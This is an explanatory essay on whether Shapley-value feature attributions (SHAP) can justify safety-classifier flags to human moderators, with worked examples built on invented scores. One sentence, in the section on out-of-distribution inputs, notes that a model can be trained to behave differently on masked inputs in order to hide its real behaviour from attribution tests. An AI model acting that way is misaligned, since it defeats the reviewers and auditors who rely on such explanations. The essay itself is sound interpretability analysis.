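# Can feature attributions justify safety classifier flags to human reviewers?

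## What a flag is and what an attribution tells a reviewer

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for violations of a safety policy, such as a platform's rule against hate speech or an AI company's rule against help with violence. When the score passes a threshold, the system flags the text. On many services, a human reviewer then decides whether the flag stands. The reviewer has the text, the policy and usually little time, and a score of 0.87 alone does not show what to look for. Developers offer feature attributions to guide the reviewer. An attribution gives each word a number for its contribution to the score, and the reviewer sees these numbers as highlighting in the text. The best-known attributions are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. The methods and software that apply this rule to model predictions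 are called SHAP.

Whether a reviewer should treat a highlight as a reason for the flag depends on whether the highlighted words drove the score, whether someone could get other words highlighted instead, and whether people decide better with highlights than without them. Each of these can be true or false independently of the others.

### From a score to a decision

Large social platforms usually remove a post immediately, without human review, if their software flags it with high confidence, according to *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), a study with moderators at Snapchat. Trained reviewers judge the remaining suspected violations, the posts that users report, and the appeals. Scoring a post and acting on it can be separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts, for example, whether a post is hate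 speech, and a second system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team.

AI companies work in a similar way. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* says that when the automated review misses its confidence threshold in a complex case, authorised employees review the prompts and answers and confirm or correct the classification. At OpenAI, classifiers and other tools flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then assess it together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and the user can appeal a penalty. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that people review flags because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

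The reviewer's queue holds mostly texts on which the classifier was unsure and decisions that somebody disputes, so it is not a representative sample of what people post. An explanation has to be useful for these cases, where the classifier is probably weakest.

The threshold is a policy choice. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Such a change clears many texts without changing their scores.

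There is dispute over how much of this work people will keep. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that large language models have already replaced half of the human review requests at Meta, and that the company expects them to handle 90 percent of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves high-impact decisions for people, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports Meta employees' complaints that the new systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta responds that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. If the company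 is right, the cases that still reach a person will be harder on average than before. It is also unclear what makes human reviewers effective. Mahlow (2026), in *Factors That Matter*, a review of the literature on moderation, identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful, and describes the quality of joint decisions by humans and AI as poorly understood.

A guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's prompts or answers. It usually returns a label (safe or unsafe), often a policy category, and sometimes a score. A category such as "violence" identifies the relevant rule for the reviewer, but not the words that triggered the flag. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, observe that three openly available guard models, Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, have no built-in explanations. They argue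 that reviewers and auditors may need to see the rationale for blocking a prompt so they can check it against the organisation's policies or the law. SHAP can add an explanation from outside the model, because it needs only the classifier's scores.

### How the Shapley value divides a score

For a very simple classifier, attribution is easy. If the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, each feature's contribution is its own term in the sum. Modern classifiers do not work like that, since the effect of one word depends on the others. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the Shapley value with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Each employee's share is a weighted average of the extra profit from adding that employee to every possible group of colleagues.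 For a text, the words take the place of the employees and the classifier's score takes the place of the profit:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

*D* is the set of words that share the credit (the "players"), *S* is any group of them without word *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the words in *S* are present. The bracket on the right is the change in score when word *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*, so the sum is the average change from adding word *i* over all possible orders of adding the words. Much of this formula's appeal is that it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms.

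The rule *v*, called the value function, is not part of the classifier. Chen and colleagues write that a machine learning model is not a game by default, so someone must first define what it means for a feature to be absent. A missing word's baseline is whatever takes its place, which may be nothing, a neutral word or a sample from data.

The text "how do I kill a Python process" is a routine question about stopping a running program. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of prompts that are clearly safe but share their vocabulary with unsafe ones. *aiXamine* (2025), which reuses the set to evaluate language models, lists a close variant of this text, "How can I kill a Python process?", beside its unsafe counterpart, "How can I kill a person?". Suppose a classifier flags every text that scores above 0.5 and gives this one 0.60. The players are "kill", "Python" and "process". A missing player is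 deleted from the text, and the other words always stay. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Players present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| kill | 0.90 |
| Python | 0.05 |
| process | 0.05 |
| kill, Python | 0.85 |
| kill, process | 0.65 |
| Python, process | 0.05 |
| kill, Python, process | 0.60 |

Three words can be added in six orders. Each row below starts from 0.05, adds the words one at a time, and credits each word with the change that results from adding it.

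| Order of arrival | kill | Python | process |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill, Python, process | +0.85 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| kill, process, Python | +0.85 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Python, kill, process | +0.80 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Python, process, kill | +0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| process, kill, Python | +0.60 | −0.05 | 0 |
| process, Python, kill | +0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.70 | −0.025 | −0.125 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.55, the difference between the score of the full text (0.60) and the score with no players (0.05). "Kill" gets more credit when it is added before "process", because "process" reduces its effect on the score.

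Three words need eight scores. Twenty words would need more than a million, so SHAP software usually approximates. Kernel SHAP, a common variant, can score a sample of the word groups and fit a weighted linear regression to the results. *WebSHAP* (Wang and Chau, 2023) runs it in a web browser on a toxicity detector and colours the background of each token (the word or piece of a word that the model reads) to show whether it raised or lowered the score, and by how much. In its example, "stupid" and "down" contribute strongly to the toxicity score. On the same scale, "kill" would have a strong colour and "process" a faint tint of the opposite colour. A display that marks only the words that raised the score would highlight only "kill", and the reviewer would lose the one sign that the classifier had responded to the technical context.

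### Three questions about one flag

The word "kill" raised the score. Without it, no combination of the other players scores above 0.05. The calculation is exact and nobody has tampered with it, so the attribution identifies the cause correctly for this value function.

The flag is wrong under the policy, since no sensible rule against violence forbids stopping a program, but neither table shows this. An attribution divides up the score whether or not the score is correct. "Kill" would presumably also receive most of the score in "How can I kill a person?", so the reviewer would see much the same highlight on a correct flag and a false one. Islam and Surdeanu use nearly the same pair of prompts, and their account suggests that such an error could arise because "kill" appears mostly in unsafe prompts in the training data, although it is harmless in a question about a computer process.

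The right decision sometimes depends on a fact outside the text. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a historical racial slur, which can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. A word attribution can divide credit only among the words the classifier received, so highlighting them can't settle a case that depends on who is speaking to whom.

A reviewer cannot tell from Shapley values alone what would change the verdict. Deleting "kill" lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.05, a drop of 0.55, but the word's Shapley value is 0.70. Subtracting that from 0.60 would give −0.10, which is not a possible score. The Shapley value is larger than the drop because it also averages over fragments such as "how do I kill a", which nobody submitted. Replacing "kill" with "stop" might well clear the flag too, but none of the eight scores is for a text containing "stop",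 so the attribution gives no information about that edit. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.65, the flag would disappear while every Shapley value stayed the same.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly separates factual explanations (which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome) from normative ones (why the relevant standards are just), actionable ones (how to correct the outcome or get it reviewed) and institutional ones (who approved the judgment and who supervises it). Having one kind does not guarantee having the others. SHAP explanations are factual, and the paper adds that feature contributions do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification.

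### Explaining a score and justifying a flag

Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. A justification gives the reasons a decision is good, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that it need not describe how anyone reached the decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that an explanation describes how the system arrived at its prediction, while a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. It also warns that a rational-looking basis for an unjustifiable decision can nudge people into not contesting it.

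*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, points out that a reason for a decision is typically a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. An attribution such as "'kill' contributed 0.70" contains no such rule, because it describes only one text. The highlights that Calabrese and colleagues showed to moderators come closer to giving a reason of this kind, because their tags connect the marked words to the clauses of a hate speech policy. In a post that calls immigrants parasites, for example, the word for the group is tagged "target" and "protected characteristic", and the insult is tagged "dehumanising comparison". However, these tags came from human annotation, and Shapley values don't include them.

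The EU's Digital Services Act requires reasons of this second sort, though for the user rather than the reviewer. Under Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a hosting service that removes or demotes content must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and an explanation of why the content is incompatible with that ground. The article does not require the service to identify the words that raised a score. Under Article 20, online platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

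Research on highlights also uses the terms faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what actually drives the classifier's output, and plausibility is how far it matches the reason a person would give. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues for keeping the two separate and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, at least where legal consequences depend on it. Plausibility is easier to measure, and researchers often do so by comparing the model's highlights with human ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right. Faithfulness has no known correct answer to compare against, because nobody can directly observe the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with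 Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available tests as proxies that rely on different assumptions, and still considers validating faithfulness an open problem.

The worked example shows why the two are hard for a reviewer to tell apart. Suppose the invented classifier's score would also collapse without the opening "how do I". The calculation never removed those words, so the Shapley values would be the same. "Kill" would still look like the main reason for the flag, and the reviewer could not tell from the values that the score also depended on the opening.

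To justify a flag, a reason must be true of the classifier, relevant to the policy, and able to help the reviewer tell right flags from wrong ones. It must be true of the classifier because a reviewer who gives the flag any weight as evidence needs to know what the flag was based on. If a post plainly breaks a rule, the reviewer can uphold its removal whatever the classifier was responding to, but then the reviewer's own reading justifies the removal and the highlight adds nothing to that justification.

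*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions when it lets the person check the system's answer. In the Python case, the highlight might let a reviewer who programs see that the flag rests on one word, recognise the harmless sense and dismiss the flag in a second or two. But a reviewer who has never heard of killing a process sees "kill" highlighted in a text that a safety system has already marked as dangerous, and may well take the highlight as confirmation of the danger.

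## What the Shapley axioms guarantee

Many rules could divide a classifier's score among the words of a text. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that, as Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953, it is the only way to divide a joint gain that satisfies four axioms. The theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function, and that choice can determine which words a reviewer sees marked.

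### Four axioms and one formula

Efficiency means that the values add up to the total change in score from all the players together, as they did in the Python prompt: $\sum_i \phi_i = v(D) - v(\varnothing)$.

Symmetry means that words *i* and *j* get equal values if adding either one to any group of the other words changes the score by the same amount. For example, if "idiot" and "moron" affect a classifier's score equally in every combination, they get equally strong highlights.

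A dummy is a word that never changes the score, whatever other words are present, and the dummy axiom gives it a value of zero. Some words that the classifier does use can also get zero, so a reviewer who sees a user's name unmarked can't conclude from the axiom that the classifier ignored it.

Linearity covers combined scores, so if an operator averages the scores of two classifiers, each feature's attribution for the average is the average of its two attributions. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains classifiers of financial text, uses the axiom to compare categories, because the attribution for the difference between two category scores equals the difference between the two attributions. A moderator could use the same method to find out which words favoured "threat" over "insult".

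*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the short proof that only one formula satisfies these four axioms. The proof uses all-or-nothing games, whose value is 1 when every member of some group *T* is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, the dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside *T*, and symmetry and efficiency give each member an equal share, 1/|*T*|. Every value function that is 0 when no players are present is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, so linearity determines each player's share in all of them.

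The Python prompt shows the steps. After subtracting the starting score of 0.05, the eight scores are the sum of three all-or-nothing games:

| Group that must be complete | Weight | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|
| kill | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| kill, Python | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| kill, process | −0.25 | −0.125 |

"Kill" belongs to all three groups, so it gets 0.85 − 0.025 − 0.125 = 0.70. The other two words get −0.025 and −0.125, their halves of the negative terms. These are the only values that satisfy the axioms for the eight scores.

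Dropping an axiom allows other rules. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) argues against requiring symmetry when two features carry the same information and one is known to cause the other, because an analyst might want to credit only the cause. Its alternative gives some orders of arrival more weight than others and keeps the other three axioms. Software documentation often cites a different list, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introducing SHAP: local accuracy (another name for efficiency), missingness and consistency. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that these three conditions don't single out the Shapley value. Suppose the score is the product of three features, all equal to 1 in this case and 0 when absent. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of the credit. A rule that always adds the features in one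 fixed order gives all the credit to the last. That rule also meets Lundberg and Lee's three conditions, and symmetry is the only Shapley axiom it violates.

### Several Shapley values for one text

*Ben-Misandry* (2026), which builds a classifier for anti-male hate in Bengali, describes SHAP as "the unique attribution satisfying local accuracy, missingness, and consistency". In the accompanying formula, *v*(*S*) is the model's output "restricted to" the words in *S*. That phrase does not specify what the classifier receives as input in place of the other words.

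Sundararajan and Najmi compare three ways of settling it. In the table, *f* is the classifier, *x* is the flagged text and *x′* is a baseline.

| Version | Score of a group *S* | Meaning for a text |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | The average score of texts in the data that share the words in *S* |
| Baseline | $f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S})$ | The score of this text with a fixed stand-in for every other word |
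| Random baseline | $E_{x'}[f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S})]$ | The average score with stand-ins drawn from data, whatever the words in *S* are |

These versions measure different things. According to Sarpong and Commey, a baseline attribution concerns what would happen to the prediction if someone set a feature to its baseline value, while a conditional attribution concerns how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature. In content moderation, the baseline attribution is about the classifier alone, but the conditional one also depends on which words tend to appear together in people's posts.

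Sundararajan and Najmi show how much this matters with a model that takes inputs *x* and *y* but doesn't use *x* and outputs *y*².

| *x* | *y* | Output | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | almost none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | about half |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | about half |

The first row is the case to explain. With neither input known, the expected output is about 2.5, the average of 1 and 4, which leaves 22.5 of the output of 25 to divide between the two inputs. Under the conditional version, learning that *x* is 5 leaves only the first row possible, so the expected output jumps to 25 even though the model never reads *x*. Learning that *y* is 5 has the same effect. Whichever input comes first gets credit for the whole 22.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 11.25 on average. With a baseline of *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, switching *x* to 5 changes nothing, so *x* gets zero and *y* gets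 the full 24-point rise from 1 to 25.

The theorem still holds here because its axioms apply to the conditional value function, in which the input *x* is not a dummy even though the model ignores it.

An invented classifier scores a post 0.90 if it contains "idiot" and 0.10 otherwise. In its data, one post in ten contains both "idiot" and the dialect word "innit", and the rest contain neither, so the average score is 0.18. For a flagged post with both words, the conditional version divides the 0.72 difference between the post's score and the average equally between the two words, so "innit" gets 0.36. If absent words are deleted instead, "innit" gets zero and "idiot" gets 0.80. Words in real data are less closely associated, which would shrink the dialect word's share without removing it.

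A reviewer who sees both words marked could report that the classifier penalises a dialect when it does not. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of this error in fairness audits. It also appeared in their own test on a linear model of diabetes progression, where the conditional version credited seven of the ten variables even though they were dummies. The opposite error seems worse to me for the person who wrote the post, since the reviewer might start to treat the dialect as part of the offence.

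*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the view of the conditional version's defenders that indirect influence is worth detecting, because a model can discriminate through a stand-in, as lenders did when they used neighbourhoods in place of race. That is a good reason for an auditor to want conditional values. But a reviewer deciding on one post needs to know what the classifier responded to, and conditional values mix that with facts about who writes what.

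Reviewers probably seldom see the pure conditional version. Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP is defined conditionally, but its algorithm samples the missing features from data without regard to the ones present, which amounts to a random baseline. Text explainers can also replace missing features with a fixed stand-in such as a mask token.

### The case for a baseline, and its price

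Sundararajan and Najmi favour the baseline version, which they call Baseline Shapley, mainly because its axioms hold for the model itself. A word that the classifier never uses gets zero, whatever other words it appears with in the data. Baseline Shapley also satisfies linearity, which means that a feature's attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of its attributions for each. The conditional version does not. In their example, it gives *y* 22.5 for the model *y*² when *y* is that model's only input, and nothing for a second model that outputs *x*, but 13.25 for the sum of the two models.

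A uniqueness theorem also shows that Baseline Shapley is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further axioms. One makes the attribution independent of units, so that a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The other requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature increases, the feature's credit never falls either. For words, which are either present or absent, the units axiom adds little, but the other ensures that a word that can only raise the score never gets negative credit.

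Conditional averages also have a practical problem. They require texts that share each group of words with the flagged text, and for a group of more than a few words, the data may contain no such text except the flagged one itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value of a case is unique in the data, all features get equal credit, regardless of how the model uses them.

The new theorem still takes the baseline as given. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product of two features, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. Against (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit because only it differs from the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see some benefit in being able to choose the baseline. For example, if the baseline keeps a rejected loan applicant's age as it is, the explanation can be in terms of things the applicant could change.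 But they concede that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two families a "catch-22", because a baseline forces the classifier to score inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as the fragment "how do I a process". Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, find no consensus on which family to use. They propose a value function that accounts for both the model and how likely each input is, and prove that it is the only one that satisfies their own axioms. It does not satisfy Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms, so different methods can each be the only one that satisfies a particular set of axioms.

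For a reviewer, the baseline version is easier to defend as evidence about the classifier, provided the reviewer knows what replaced the missing words.

### What averaging hides

Even with the value function settled, different classifiers can produce the same attribution. For example, one classifier for illegal drug sales might flag a post if it contains "pills" or "discount", while another flags it only if it contains both. Absent words are deleted, and a score of 1 means a flag.

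| Words present | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| pills | 1 | 0 |
| discount | 1 | 0 |
| pills, discount | 1 | 1 |

For a post with both words, the first word added gets all the credit in the either-word classifier, and the second gets it all in the both-words classifier. Averaging over the two orders gives each word 0.5 in both cases, so the reviewer sees identical highlights, even though removing one word clears the flag only in the both-words classifier. The difference also affects how much weight the reviewer should give the flag. The both-words classifier has at least detected something like an offer of cheap pills, whereas the either-word classifier would also flag a shoe shop's discount.

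*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar pair of formulas, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. When all three features equal 1 and each averages 0 in the data, every feature gets a Shapley value of 1 under both formulas. But raising $x_2$ alone increases the second formula's output twice as much as the first's.

In their other, more severe example, an invented admissions rule uses only gender and department, and admits men to one department and women to the other. For a woman rejected by the first department, both Shapley values are zero, even though a man would have been admitted. Her gender raises the score when it is added first and lowers it by the same amount when it is added second, so the two effects cancel. Similarly, a word that raises a toxicity score in some combinations and lowers it in others could stay unmarked even though changing it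 could reverse the verdict.

*Shapley Residuals* proposes a warning sign for such cases. A feature's residual measures how much its contribution depends on which other features are present, and it is zero only if the contribution is always the same. The residuals for "pills" and "discount" would be nonzero, but they would be the same size for both classifiers, so a reviewer would learn that the 0.5 is unreliable but not which rule the classifier follows.

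### The objection to additivity

Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to the additivity form of the linearity axiom, which requires the values for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the values for each game. They argue that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning, and quote Osborne and Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The axiom gives sensible results for a model that adds up separate effects, since each feature gets its own term. But for a model that multiplies independent features centred on zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

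They also doubt that people can use an average over all orders as an explanation. People usually explain an event by contrasting it with a particular alternative, and some contrasts matter more than others. Each word is necessary for the flag in the both-words classifier and sufficient for it in the either-word classifier. A person explaining the flag would mention this difference first, but averaging removes it.

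The objection has less force where adding scores is a real operation, as when an operator averages two classifiers or compares two categories. It is hard to say what the two games would be inside a single neural network. It is less clear how often this distorts explanations of real text classifiers. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) examined false alarms by a news-bias classifier and found that many of the top-ranked words had negative SHAP values, although the classifier had labeled the articles biased with high confidence. The paper suggests that interactions or missing context may be responsible. Many small positive values could produce the same pattern, so it is only weak evidence of interactions.

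### Reporting words together

A natural reply is to keep the Shapley framework and give credit to groups of words as well. For two words, the joint effect on top of a group *S* is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The pairwise Shapley-Taylor index credits each word with what it adds on its own and each pair with an average of this joint effect. This distinguishes the two drug classifiers. For the either-word classifier, the index gives each word +1 and the pair −1, because the second word is redundant. For the both-words classifier, it gives each word 0 and the pair +1. In the Python prompt, "kill" gets +0.85, "kill" with "process" gets −0.25, and "kill" with "Python" gets −0.05. The index thus shows the technical context as an effect on "kill", whereas ordinary Shapley values show it as a faint tint on "process".

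The number of word groups that could interact grows quickly with the length of a text. A post of 20 words has 190 pairs, and a text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs, while its own method handles around 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model runs by a factor of ten. It masks random sets of words, records the model's output, fits a set of decision trees to the results and extracts the important interactions from the trees. Its tests covered four datasets, including film reviews of 256 to 512 words with a sentiment classifier, question answering and image captions. Across the four, its explanations predicted the model's output on masked inputs roughly 15 to 25 percent better than a method that scores each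 feature separately. This is good evidence that interactions matter in language models, though none of the four tasks was moderation.

Including interactions makes explanations harder to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to keep their explanations accurate, and a coloured background cannot show even one pair without another mark linking the words. The signs are also hard to interpret. A negative pair can mean that two insults repeat each other, or that "process" makes "kill" harmless, and the reader has to check the single-word terms to tell which. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, write that complex interactions between words or phrases "remain difficult to interpret for researchers". Yu helped develop interaction methods as a co-author of both *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX*.

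A small study of numerical data supports this. In *FINCH*, Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) asked five machine learning experts to try a tool for exploring interactions. All five struggled with the view that separated a feature's own effect from its interactions, though three eventually felt they understood it. A moderator with a long queue is unlikely to do better. But all five experts readily edited the inputs and watched how the prediction changed. That would be enough for the post about pills. If the flag remains when either word is deleted alone but disappears when both are, the reviewer is dealing with the either-word classifier.

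## How a word is removed from a text

Before software can calculate Shapley values for a text, an engineer has to decide what the classifier receives in place of a missing word. The engineer also decides whether to measure the classifier's score as a probability or on another scale, and whether to assign the values to tokens, words or phrases. Often these choices are just a software package's defaults, and the reviewer sees only the resulting highlight.

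### What goes into the gap

Deletion, as in the Python prompt, compares the text with the same text without the word. A user could write that version, but it is often ungrammatical ("how do I a Python process").

Replacing a word with a placeholder, such as a pad or mask token, keeps the other words in position. Software adds pad tokens to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have equal length. A mask token marks a hidden word that language models such as BERT learn to predict during training. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, replace absent words with pad tokens and call this common practice. Users don't write either token, so the comparison concerns only the classifier, and its result depends on how the classifier processes the placeholder.

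Replacing a word with a neutral one, such as "kill" with "find", gives a contrast that people can follow. But someone has to choose the neutral word, and the contrast depends on that choice.

A language model can also fill the gap, and the software then averages the classifier's score over several guesses. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares this method with deleting the word, substituting the mask token, replacing the word's internal representation with zeros, and making the classifier's attention mechanism skip the word. The guesses read naturally, but they depend on the words that remain. For the gap in "how do I … a Python process", a language model may well suggest "kill", because programmers often use that phrase. The removed word is then back in the text, and its measured effect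 shrinks. This method applies the conditional value function, which shares credit among words that tend to occur together.

### The Python prompt with other words in the gaps

Suppose the engineer replaces "kill" with "find", "Python" with "local" and "process" with "developer". All eight texts are now questions somebody could ask. The scores are again invented, and the last column repeats the earlier scores for deletion.

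| Players present | Text the classifier receives | Score | Score with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | how do I find a local developer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| kill | how do I kill a local developer | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Python | how do I find a Python developer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| process | how do I find a local process | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| kill, Python | how do I kill a Python developer | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| kill, process | how do I kill a local process | 0.55 | 0.65 |
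| Python, process | how do I find a Python process | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| all three | how do I kill a Python process | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Averaging over the six orders gives these Shapley values:

| Word | With replacement words | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| kill | +0.727 | +0.70 |
| Python | +0.012 | −0.025 |
| process | −0.188 | −0.125 |

The attribution for "Python" has changed sign, although the classifier and the flagged text are the same. When "kill" and "process" are already present, filling a gap with "Python" lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.60, but replacing "local" with "Python" raises it from 0.55 to 0.60. Both values are correct for the comparison they measure. A display that marks only the words that raised the score would leave "Python" unmarked in the first case and tint it faintly in the second.

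A reviewer could more easily misread the larger value for "process", −0.188, as a measure of how much the technical context lowered the classifier's score. Part of it comes from "developer", because the classifier gives a higher score to a question about killing a developer than to the fragment "how do I kill a".

*Shapley in Context* uses replacement words with FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial statements from −1 to 1. In one example, a company's report of "strong earnings for this quarter" scores 0.94. The neutral version drops "strong", replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "for this quarter" with "for this year", and scores −0.04. The resulting attributions are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". With "stable" instead of "strong", the statement scores 0.87, and the attribution for "earnings" rises to 0.34 although its replacement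 is the same. The paper's explanation is that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable.

The same work proves that, with this kind of baseline, if one word always gives a score at least as high as another in the same place, it gets at least as much credit. A word that can only raise the score never gets negative credit, and this rule covers "kill", which scores higher than "find" in all four pairs of texts in the table. The rule doesn't determine whether "Python" gets positive or negative credit, because "Python" lowers the score next to "developer" and raises it next to "process". The finance examples are also favourable cases, because the researchers picked both the sentences and a suitable replacement for each phrase. A system that explains thousands of flags a day would need to pick replacements automatically.

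### Texts unlike the training data

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data on which the model was trained. A text full of mask tokens usually is, and so is a fragment such as "how do I a". Replacing the removed word with another reduces the problem, but the result can still be a question people rarely ask, such as "how do I kill a local developer".

Hase and colleagues object to such inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends partly on the random numbers used to start training and on technical settings. They are not convinced by the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the score fell because the classifier lost information or because the input was strange. For a given trained model, they point out, it is clear that the score changed because the engineer replaced the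 words.

They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a rating, the software replaces the word with a mask token and compares the two outputs. The mask token never occurred in the dictionary, so the model could not learn a rating for it, yet every explanation depends on the rating the model gives it. Similarly, two copies of a safety classifier, trained on the same posts from different random starting points, could agree on a flag but produce different highlights. The objection also applies to tests that evaluate an explanation by removing words. Sarpong and Commey note that someone can also train a model to behave differently on these unnatural inputs to hide how it behaves on real ones.

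To help the classifier handle missing words, Hase and colleagues also trained it on incomplete texts. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label but only 5 to 50 percent of the tokens, chosen at random. The resulting models handled missing words much better and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets.

The remedy has another drawback. A copy of a threatening post may lose the threat but keep the label "threat", so the classifier learns how likely a threat is given the remaining words. Chen and colleagues list this kind of training among the ways to estimate the conditional version. A dialect word that often appears beside insults could therefore get credit again. The remedy also requires retraining the classifier, so it doesn't help an operator who rents one from another company.

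### How much the baseline changes in practice

Whether a removed word is replaced with a mask token or a pad token can change a model's output, especially in longer texts. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) recorded a model's output on texts made up entirely of one or the other. With a single token, the output was 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for pad. With 25 tokens, it was 0.05 for mask and 0.80 for pad, and with 100 tokens, it was 0.07 for mask and 1.12 for pad.

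Their own attribution method, a variant of Integrated Gradients, isn't based on Shapley values, but its values also add up to the difference between the full text's score and the baseline's. If a text of 100 tokens scored 2.00 on this scale, its words' values would add up to 1.93 against a baseline of mask tokens but only 0.88 against one of pad tokens. Sinha Roy and Kundu prefer the mask token because the model's output for it is closer to zero. That may not be enough, because an output near zero can be an accident of training, as the dictionary example shows.

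In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked the language model Qwen 3.8 27B to choose between two flights in 16 versions of a question, and divided the answer's score among the 49 pieces of each prompt. When he replaced absent words with an empty string instead of an underscore, 228 of the 784 values changed sign, though some of these reversals are probably sampling noise in values close to zero. The median rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order, so much of the ranking changed too. Five sets of random tokens gave similar results.

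The total for the prices and travel times changed much less, from a median of 19 percent of all credit to 25 percent. The choice of baseline therefore matters fairly little to a researcher who studies such totals, but it matters more to a reviewer, because a highlight consists of individual words.

Deleting a word can also leave a double space or a stray comma, which could itself change the score. That change would then be wrongly attributed to the missing word. In another of Mohammadi's tests, adding five blank lines after the question lowered a model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593.

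### Learning a baseline

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, try to calculate the right baseline. They argue against judging a replacement by how odd it looks to people, because models differ in what they respond to. A good baseline should remove every joint effect that involves the missing feature and create no new ones.

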